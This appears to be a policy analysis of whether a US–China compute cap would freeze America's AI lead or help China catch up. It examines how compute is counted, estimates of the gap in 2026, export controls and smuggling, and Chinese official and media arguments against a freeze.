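# Would a US–China compute cap freeze the American AI lead or help China catch up?

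## What a compute cap is, and the two fears about it

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used for artificial intelligence. A cap between the United States and China, which have the two leading AI industries, might restrict the size of any one training run, the number of chips each country holds, or the worldwide total. As of December 2026, no such cap exists. People who favor one mostly want time. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that methods for keeping AI under human control lag behind AI itself, and that researchers lack time more than they lack chips, energy or money.

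People in both countries are suspicious of the idea, for opposite reasons. Many in China expect that a limit set near present levels would make a temporary American lead permanent. Many in the United States expect that China would keep building factories and power plants under the limit and be ahead when it ended.

### What a limit would count

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program with billions of adjustable numbers on huge quantities of text, images or practice tasks, and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to make its answers slightly better. The developer and its customers then use the trained model to answer questions or do work, which engineers call inference. The same chips can usually do both, so a data center that serves customers this week could train a new model next week. Anyone who drafts a cap has to decide how to handle that possibility.

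Engineers count the work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of the hardware. The two relate as distance does to speed:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running time

A developer that runs 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With half the chips, it could do the same computation in 200 days.

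So it matters which side of the equation a treaty limits. A per-run limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would rule out the run in the example at any speed. A national stock cap limits the total performance of the chips a country may hold, so one fast chip counts the same as two chips of half the speed. A stock cap of 50,000 such chips would permit the run but make it slower.

AI progress comes from better methods, data and skilled people as well as computing power. The main reason to cap computing power is that inspectors could count it. Training methods can be sent by email, while advanced chips are physical goods with sales records, and only a handful of companies can make them. The largest data centers draw as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide. Small sites are easier to hide, and nobody has yet run an inspection system of this kind between rival powers.

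Computing power is also an imperfect proxy for what a treaty would aim to limit, which is how capable the models are. The capability ceiling, the highest level of ability developers can reach while obeying the cap, can rise even if the cap stays fixed. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, a model that would previously have exceeded the FLOP limit can now fit within it.

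A breakout is a country's rapid move beyond the cap's limits, whether by cheating, withdrawing from the agreement, or waiting for it to expire. How fast the country can move depends on its latent capacity, meaning the chip factories, power supply, skills and designs that the cap doesn't restrict and that the country can later turn into AI compute. The breakout balance describes which side would gain more, and sooner, if the limits ended.

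### The two fears, and when each could come true

The Chinese fear is that a cap would preserve the American lead. The United States has more AI compute than China and, other things equal, more compute means stronger models and more copies of them at work. China can close the gap only by building faster than the United States, which a cap near present levels would prohibit. But if both countries had the same ceiling, well above China's present stock and at or below America's, the cap would allow China to catch up while the United States could not expand.

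The American fear is that China would spend the agreement building what the cap doesn't limit. The cap covers chips and training runs, but not power plants, factories or half-finished data centers unless the negotiators include them. China could keep building all of these while the agreement lasted. When it ended, the country with more idle capacity would add chips faster, and the American lead would offer much less protection. This argument depends on Chinese suppliers expanding faster than American ones under the cap. If both expanded at the same rate, neither country would gain on the other by waiting.

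The two arguments describe different periods, though people often present them as rivals. A toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. The United States begins with 100 units of AI compute and China with 20. American suppliers can add 60 units every year. Chinese suppliers can add 12 in the first year, and their capacity grows steadily to 100 a year by the fifth year, then stays there. Chips never wear out. In one case there is no cap. In the other, a cap freezes each country's stock for five years while China keeps building factories, and then expires.

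| End of year | US / China, no cap | Ratio | US / China, five-year cap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 20 | 5.0 | 100 / 20 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 400 / 300 | 1.33 | 100 / 20 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 460 / 400 | 1.15 | 160 / 120 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 520 / 500 | 1.04 | 220 / 220 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 580 / 600 | 0.97 | 280 / 320 | 0.88 |

In year 5 the Chinese complaint is right, because the American stock is still five times China's, when without a cap it would have been only a third larger. By year 7 the American complaint is right as well, because China has drawn level sooner than it would have in an open race, and a year later it is further ahead. Over its five years the cap has kept the United States from adding 300 units and China from adding 280, since American suppliers would have built faster in the first three years and Chinese suppliers in the last two. It has also left both stocks small, so what each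 country's factories produce in later years changes the balance more.

The outcome depends above all on the assumption that Chinese factories grow while they cannot sell AI chips at home. Somebody would have to pay for that growth, perhaps the state or buyers of other kinds of chips. If Chinese capacity stays at 12 units a year, the ratio stays at five to one during and after the cap, so the first fear would be right throughout and the second would be wrong. The calculation also leaves out any lasting benefits from five years of superior compute. The American lead might yield discoveries, revenue or military advantages that outlast the cap, or AI systems that do more and more of the work of building their successors.

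These fears would complicate negotiations. An American government worried about China catching up after the cap ends would also want to limit Chinese chip factories, which would prolong the freeze beyond the agreement. China, worried about being held behind during the cap, would want room to grow toward parity, which is the catch-up the Americans fear.

### What the two governments discussed in 2026

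On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." The signers included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By September the letter had more than 1,300 signers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies, according to the Center for American Progress. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reproduces the text. The signers warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not specify the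 tools. A compute cap is one of several candidates, and signing the letter did not commit anyone to it.

After President Donald Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally announced it, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024, when a first round of talks led to an agreement on keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

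Prospects for any kind of limit looked poor before the next summit. On September 8 Bessent said at a public event that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. In a post that many observers took for Beijing's conditions, Chinese state television said the talks should separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition and insisted that any rules bind American companies equally. The Center for American Progress, which reported both statements, also described a Chinese proposal for joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. That proposal is closer to a limit than most of what the two sides said in public, but it applies to what models can do and would not restrict the amount of computing power.

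China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials from both countries discussed AI shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. At the summit, Trump wanted AI left "exactly where it is," while Xi spoke of keeping it always under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On September 26, both governments announced that they had agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a further round of dialogue by November. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), reported the agreement and said the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" and leaves open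 what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, added that dialogue must not drift toward global governance of the technology. A cap with inspections seems unlikely to meet that condition.

Before the third meeting, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to share testing methods and quickly warn the other side of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that two days before the leaders met, public statements still did not indicate who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

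Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks. It also reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and AI was only one of the subjects they discussed. Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" and that they had not gone into what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a second-hand summary of the interview.

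Bessent reported a more definite result the next day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

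None of this is a compute cap or an agreement to negotiate one. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen includes no limit on computing power, and the Associated Press and Stan reported none in their accounts of the September terms, which drew on the two governments' statements. Another official document from either government may have proposed a cap, but the AI agreements the leaders have announced concern dialogue, warnings and human control.

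American export controls already restrict computing power, but only China's. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened Chinese access to advanced AI chips, this time including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese firms rent capacity. Beijing regards such controls as an attempt to hold back its development. In the same Reuters report, Bessent said that the most advanced chip China may buy under license is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese buyers are ordering few of them while they try to build their own chip industry. He thought that industry was "probably many years behind." If he is right, the length of a cap would matter a great deal, because a short one might end before Chinese factories were ready to take advantage of it.

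## How large the US–China compute gap is

Estimates of the compute gap for 2026 range from about 6:1 to 31:1 in America's favor. Most of that spread comes from people counting different things. Some count all the chips a country has accumulated, while others count only what it gains in a year. Some count the chips inside China, while others count every chip a Chinese company can use. Negotiators who wanted to freeze "present levels" would have to agree on what to count before they could set a number.

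Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute, supplies most of the public figures on this subject. Its *AI Chip Owners* database compares chips by the maximum number of 8-bit operations they can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

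### Where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it

Suppose a Singaporean cloud company owns an Nvidia chip in Malaysia and rents it to ByteDance, the Chinese developer of TikTok. The chip counts as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use. Such arrangements matter because ByteDance and Alibaba train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that develops the Claude models.

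The gap is about 7 to 1 when compute is counted by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 count in which 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The count relies on customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American share was still rising, reaching 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China's share was about 18% by number of chips, but it falls to 10% when chips are weighted by performance.

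The gap is wider when counted by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The big American cloud companies owned around 16 million. But the owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others.

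That 5% also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. The estimate draws on court cases and press investigations about chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains, and on reporting about the dealers who sell them inside China. The publicly alleged cases alone come to nearly 300,000. The rest depends on how often smugglers get caught, and because plausible detection rates run from 10% to 80%, the 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China would have obtained more compute from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

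Some later evidence points toward the upper half of the range. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in December that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of cooling and other equipment, that is about a million H100s, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics, where China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending. Much of the mismatch arises because China logs where goods were made while Taiwan logs where it shipped them, and because the customs category includes ordinary servers. The prices are stronger evidence. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary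 machines. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a smaller mismatch on the Malaysian route, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 and Malaysia recording only $0.6 billion of exports.

Rented chips are the largest unknown. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* subtracts what American AI labs rent from the American cloud companies' 16 million H100-equivalents, and estimates that Chinese firms might be using between 670,000 and 9 million of the rest. The upper figure would mean that Chinese firms had more compute than American ones, which is hard to believe when DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, keeps naming compute as its main constraint. Even the lower figure would add a third to China's total. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc,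 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US agency in charge of export controls was still mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas.

The table puts these estimates side by side, in millions of H100-equivalents except in the first row.

| Counting rule | Date | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country | Added since 2022 | 72% of world | 10% of world | 7 |
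| Chips its companies own, without smuggling | End of 2025 | 16 | 1.2 | 13 |
| Chips its companies own, with smuggling | End of 2025 | 16 | 1.9 | 9 |
| Chips its companies own or rent, low rental estimate | End of 2025 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 |

All of these figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that meeting Chinese demand for AI would require 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague working from chip supply got almost the same number before the two compared results, though the author concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat their own figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China publishes so little. American compute is hard to count too. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double count of around 1 million H100-equivalents in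 its world total. The error was 5% of that total, but nearly as much as all the compute China had acquired legally.

### Weighting chips by what they can do

H100-equivalents are based on chips' specifications, not their performance in use. In 2025, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sold the Ascend 910C, whose specifications come close to the H100's. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed about 60% as well as the H100. Some of the difference comes from Nvidia's more mature software, which keeps more of the chip in use.

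The size of the gap also depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic but has only twice the memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can write out an answer, so one B300 could reasonably be counted as about seven Huawei chips or as only two, depending on how much weight each measure gets.

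A treaty's choice of weights would therefore matter for years. Under a fixed ceiling, a low weight for Huawei's chips would let China hold more of them. If the weights followed real performance, better Huawei software could push China over the limit without any new chips. The American side has the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. Inspectors who counted only operations would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

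### What each country adds in a year

The gap is much wider in new chips. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips during the year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so in H100-equivalents the totals are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. By that measure Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of the uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei.

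Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. About a third of its 2026 chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and the stockpile should run out this year. Half use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory is growing quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives a gap of about 100 to 1, so Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese memory.

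Anthropic gives similar figures, with Huawei producing 4% of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These match McGuire's deliberately generous case, which assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, twice McGuire's median assumption. The median case gives under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic's paper thus understates the production gap relative to the median case in McGuire, its apparent source, although Epoch's later estimate for 2026 was close to the generous case. Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of the total for all American AI chips, including those of Google and Amazon.

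How much compute China gains in a year depends on what it buys as well as what it produces. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that in 2026 the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China if no chips were exported or smuggled. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below 4. In the most aggressive export scenario, China would gain slightly more than the United States. Trump declined to allow the B30A but approved the older H200. The institute's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculated that the licensing rule could permit sales of up to a million H200s. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had so far ordered few.

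In both of the futures that Anthropic describes for 2028, Chinese chip factories are weak and China depends on American chips. In the first, Washington tightens its controls and stops China from smuggling chips or renting them overseas. The compute gap keeps widening, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Washington leaves those loopholes open or loosens the rules, and Chinese models trail by only a few months because China uses American chips and trains its models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues for tighter controls in the paper and doesn't estimate how likely either future is. The danger that American critics see in a cap is different, because it depends on Chinese chip factories becoming strong.

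### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 19, American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule that took effect that day should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions.

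*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US rule on remote access to advanced chips. Anyone who exports or transfers these chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, a tiny cluster by the standards of leading developers. Linked data centers count as one, which keeps an operator from avoiding the threshold by splitting a large customer across several small sites. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until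 mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the US.

If Washington enforces the rule and grants few licenses, Chinese firms will be able to rent fewer chips but will own the same number. The rule might affect the number of chips inside China only by creating new obstacles for smugglers in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues report that operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. They also point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

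The US government's rule assigns a chip to China when the company using it has its headquarters there, wherever the chip is and whoever owns it. American negotiators would therefore find it awkward to insist on counting chips by location alone in a treaty.

### Rhodium's projections to 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, projects the gap under two American policies. In the first, Trump treats chips as something to trade with and lets Chinese companies rent compute from the large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce controls on rental and smuggling and revoke the licenses for H200 sales. For each policy, it projects two outcomes for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

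| American policy | Gap in 2027 | 2030, Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, Chinese production grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x (the peak) | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap, from 6x to 12x. After that, the gap depends more on how well Chinese chip factories perform than on US policy. If they perform poorly, the gap would be 17x under strict enforcement and 5x under a looser policy, compared with 5x and 3x if they perform well. Rhodium Group expects an outcome between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

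Two scenarios in the table have a 5x gap, but they would be very different for anyone negotiating a cap. Under the transactional policy with weak factories, China would rent much of its compute from American companies, and Washington could cut off that access. Under strict enforcement with strong factories, China would have built most of its compute itself and could go on building, so it would have far more latent capacity at the same ratio.

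The figures deliberately measure the two countries differently. The American figure covers compute installed in the United States, while the Chinese figure covers all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Virginia, the chip could count for both countries. The comparison is useful for assessing Chinese access to compute, but a treaty could not use it without deciding which country's cap the chip falls under.

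The fast-production cases are also optimistic. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia through 2030 even if Chinese memory makers meet their expansion targets, so the slow-production column looks more likely. But Huawei is only part of the Chinese industry, and forecasts of chip output four years ahead are very uncertain.

### One formula, four ceilings

Under a hypothetical treaty, each country may keep the compute it had on a baseline date but add no more. The numbers in this example are invented but consistent with the published ranges. On October 31, 2026, before the remote-access rule, there are 4 million H100-equivalents in China, and Chinese companies rent another 3 million abroad. By March 31, 2027, after the deadline for existing data centers, there are 5 million in China, and Chinese companies rent 1 million abroad.

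| Baseline date | In China (millions) | Rented abroad (millions) | China's ceiling, counting chips in China | China's ceiling, counting chips Chinese firms use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2026 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| March 31, 2027 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The highest ceiling is 75% above the lowest, even though both come from the same formula. The later date gives China a higher ceiling if the treaty counts chips located in China, but the earlier date does if it counts the chips Chinese firms use. In the second case, by March China would have room to install a million more chips at home to replace rented ones it had lost. American negotiators would object to counting American-owned chips toward China's ceiling.

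A higher ceiling could still be the tighter limit if it also counted chips rented abroad. Under a ceiling of 4 million that covers only chips in China, Chinese firms could use 8 or 10 million in total and still comply if Washington later allowed rentals again. A ceiling of 7 million on all the chips they use would rule that out. China's preference would therefore depend on whether it expected Washington to keep the rental market closed.

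The baseline date also affects the American ceiling. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the latest annual figure is 2.6-fold. If the American stock grew at those rates, moving the baseline five months later would raise the American ceiling by 50% to 65%. China's ceiling rises by at most a quarter in the example. The later date would therefore give China a higher ceiling but a smaller share of the total.

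The two countries would also disagree about whether to count smuggled chips. Beijing would have to declare them to include them in its baseline, which would show American investigators how many had got past export controls. If it didn't declare them, its cap would be set below the compute it already had, and it would be over the limit from the first day. Washington would be reluctant to give China a permanent right to chips it obtained illegally, but refusing to count them would give China a reason to hide them from inspectors.

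Beijing could also complain more generally that Washington can change the baseline by itself. By Rhodium's figures, a freeze in 2027 would fix the gap at 7x after a year of transactional policy and at 12x after a year of strict enforcement. Washington could reply that Beijing had kept its own count low by discouraging purchases of available American chips.

With a formula like this one, the baseline is the cap, so each government would fight over the count first. They could not announce the date of the count far in advance, because companies in both countries would rush to install chips before it. A past date would avoid the rush, but negotiators would have to rely on old records. Usable records may not exist for rented chips. Cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that, to its author's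 knowledge, they do not tell the US government either.

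## The Chinese argument that a cap would freeze the American lead

The Chinese government appears to have taken no public position on a compute cap. Its related statements are about American chip controls, American complaints about copied models and, since September 2026, calls from American AI executives for the industry to slow down. Readers have to piece together the full argument that a cap would freeze the American lead from these statements. The bluntest versions come from commentators in state newspapers, not from ministries.

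### What the official texts mean by development

Chinese diplomacy on AI starts from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. In it, the Chinese government claimed that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. The government also opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development, and using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt supply chains. The text names no country, but the United States had imposed its first sweeping controls on advanced chips a year earlier.

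The UN General Assembly declared a "right to development" in 1986, and Chinese diplomats have long invoked it against conditions that richer countries attach to trade, aid or technology. Applied to AI, it amounts to a claim that nobody may obstruct a country's progress and that the advanced countries should help the others build capacity. It doesn't entitle a country to any particular amount of compute, or to parity with the leader.

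The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 treats computing power as infrastructure and sets no ceiling on it. Beijing wants the world to build more computing power, clean electricity and data centers, and wants the Global South to get help.

Xi's main statement of 2026 is even less specific. Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, is the speech that opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17. In it, Xi celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year before, and said AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo. He asked governments to oppose stretching the idea of national security and putting their own security above that of others, which is how Beijing usually describes the chip controls. He did not mention computing power or a right to development, though he warned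 against a "new historical injustice" in AI in a sentence about helping the Global South.

At a business summit in Shenzhen on November 18, the day before he met Trump, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). His call is compatible with almost any position on a cap.

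Appealing to a right that belongs to every country could also embarrass China. If China and the United States agreed on a worldwide cap and kept most of the compute for themselves, Brazil or Nigeria could make the same complaint about China that China makes about the United States.

### What the ministries said in September

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the leading AI companies to slow down and urging Washington to tighten its restrictions on China. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call to slow down.

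Two days later, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together on AI (Associated Press, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, ABC News, 2026). In the published remarks, Guo rejected Amodei's tone and his picture of China but did not address whether AI development should slow down.

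The commerce ministry's language was much harsher, but it was about distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, presented the ministry's charge of "technological hegemony" as a response to the essay. The ministry had used nearly the same words on September 9, three days before the essay appeared. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported the statement that day as an answer to a US government advisory on distillation. American agencies had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

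The statement is still the clearest official Chinese complaint about who holds the world's compute. In the English version, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry accused Washington of pursuing a "computing power monopoly." In the Chinese text carried by Hong Kong China News Agency, the spokesperson also said that AI resources that should be openly and fairly available to everyone were becoming the exclusive property of a few companies, and that distillation helps close the development gap between countries. The ministry wasn't discussing limits, but a government that thinks this way would presumably see a freeze at present shares as a monopoly backed by treaty. In the same statement, the ministry offered talks with the United States on equal terms and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies.

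### State media and its experts

Chinese state media attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown. An editorial in the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the Communist Party's People's Daily group, called his essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial also argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI, so the newspaper accepted that the risk exists.

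This suspicion had already appeared in June, when Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained about a policy paper that Anthropic had published on May 14, during Trump's visit to Beijing. The reporters thought it perverse to recommend slowing China's AI when the two governments might have been discussing cooperation.

Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, came closest to stating the freeze argument. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Zhang described the slowdown call as an attempt by the front-runners to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers." Zhang was talking about safety rules, and more about companies than countries. Liu Dian of Fudan University explained in the same article that such barriers would work because large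 companies can afford audits and compliance more easily than their challengers can. A compute cap could preserve a lead without those costs, by forbidding the side that is behind to add chips.

Other experts doubted that the Americans meant it. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that every company wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. The Global Times reporters cited Anthropic's own purchases as evidence, including a $45 billion agreement for computing power with the cloud company Nscale and a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. A company might sign the same contracts if it wanted everyone to slow down together but feared falling behind if it slowed alone. Still, the contracts gave Chinese readers a fair reason for doubt, which inspections would address better than more essays would.

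Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) that Amodei proposes restrictions meant to widen the American lead while accepting that pacing AI worldwide will require Chinese cooperation. The article quotes a passage in which Amodei openly states his aim of widening that lead.

Newspapers that wanted criticism of Amodei chose these experts, who do not speak for the government. Several mainly follow telecoms or trade. The exception is Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, who argued that Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models.

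China Central Television, the state broadcaster, had set its conditions for talks before the essay appeared. In a translation quoted by the Center for American Progress, it demanded rules "equally effective" against American companies, which included investigating companies such as Anthropic and having outsiders audit them before asking China to restrict its models.

The Center for American Progress argues that Washington has already mostly met the demand for equal rules. In 2026 the federal government restricted the release of some American models while exempting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, and an Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. But these steps apply to models, and all of Washington's chip restrictions work against China.

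### Advisers and industry

On December 2, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount." He did not want restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the South China Morning Post's report of his remarks.

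Gao's objection would apply to any slowdown, even one that treated both countries identically, so it has little to do with the American lead. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, also thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than a handful of company chiefs. Gong's model was civil aviation, where companies must meet strict safety requirements but remain free to innovate.

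Gao would make an exception and restrict systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. This category sounds narrow, but it includes much of what frightens the Americans who want to slow down. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the panel, said that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the boundaries they have set. If so, a rule like Gao's would take effect too late, and regulators would need an earlier sign of danger. The size of a training run is one candidate, though nobody at the forum seems to have proposed it.

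Chinese industry has its own reasons to object to a cap. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, said in September that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive the risks that American developers report, and should therefore speed up (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Huawei has a commercial interest in this, because it makes the chips that faster development would require. Still, Xu's point would complicate any negotiation, because a government whose own laboratories have not seen the risks would have to take a rival's word for them.

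### The argument, premise by premise

Together, these complaints form an argument against a cap. The United States has far more AI compute than China, partly because of American export controls, and a limit on both countries would preserve that gap. China cannot accept permanent second place, so it should refuse the limit.

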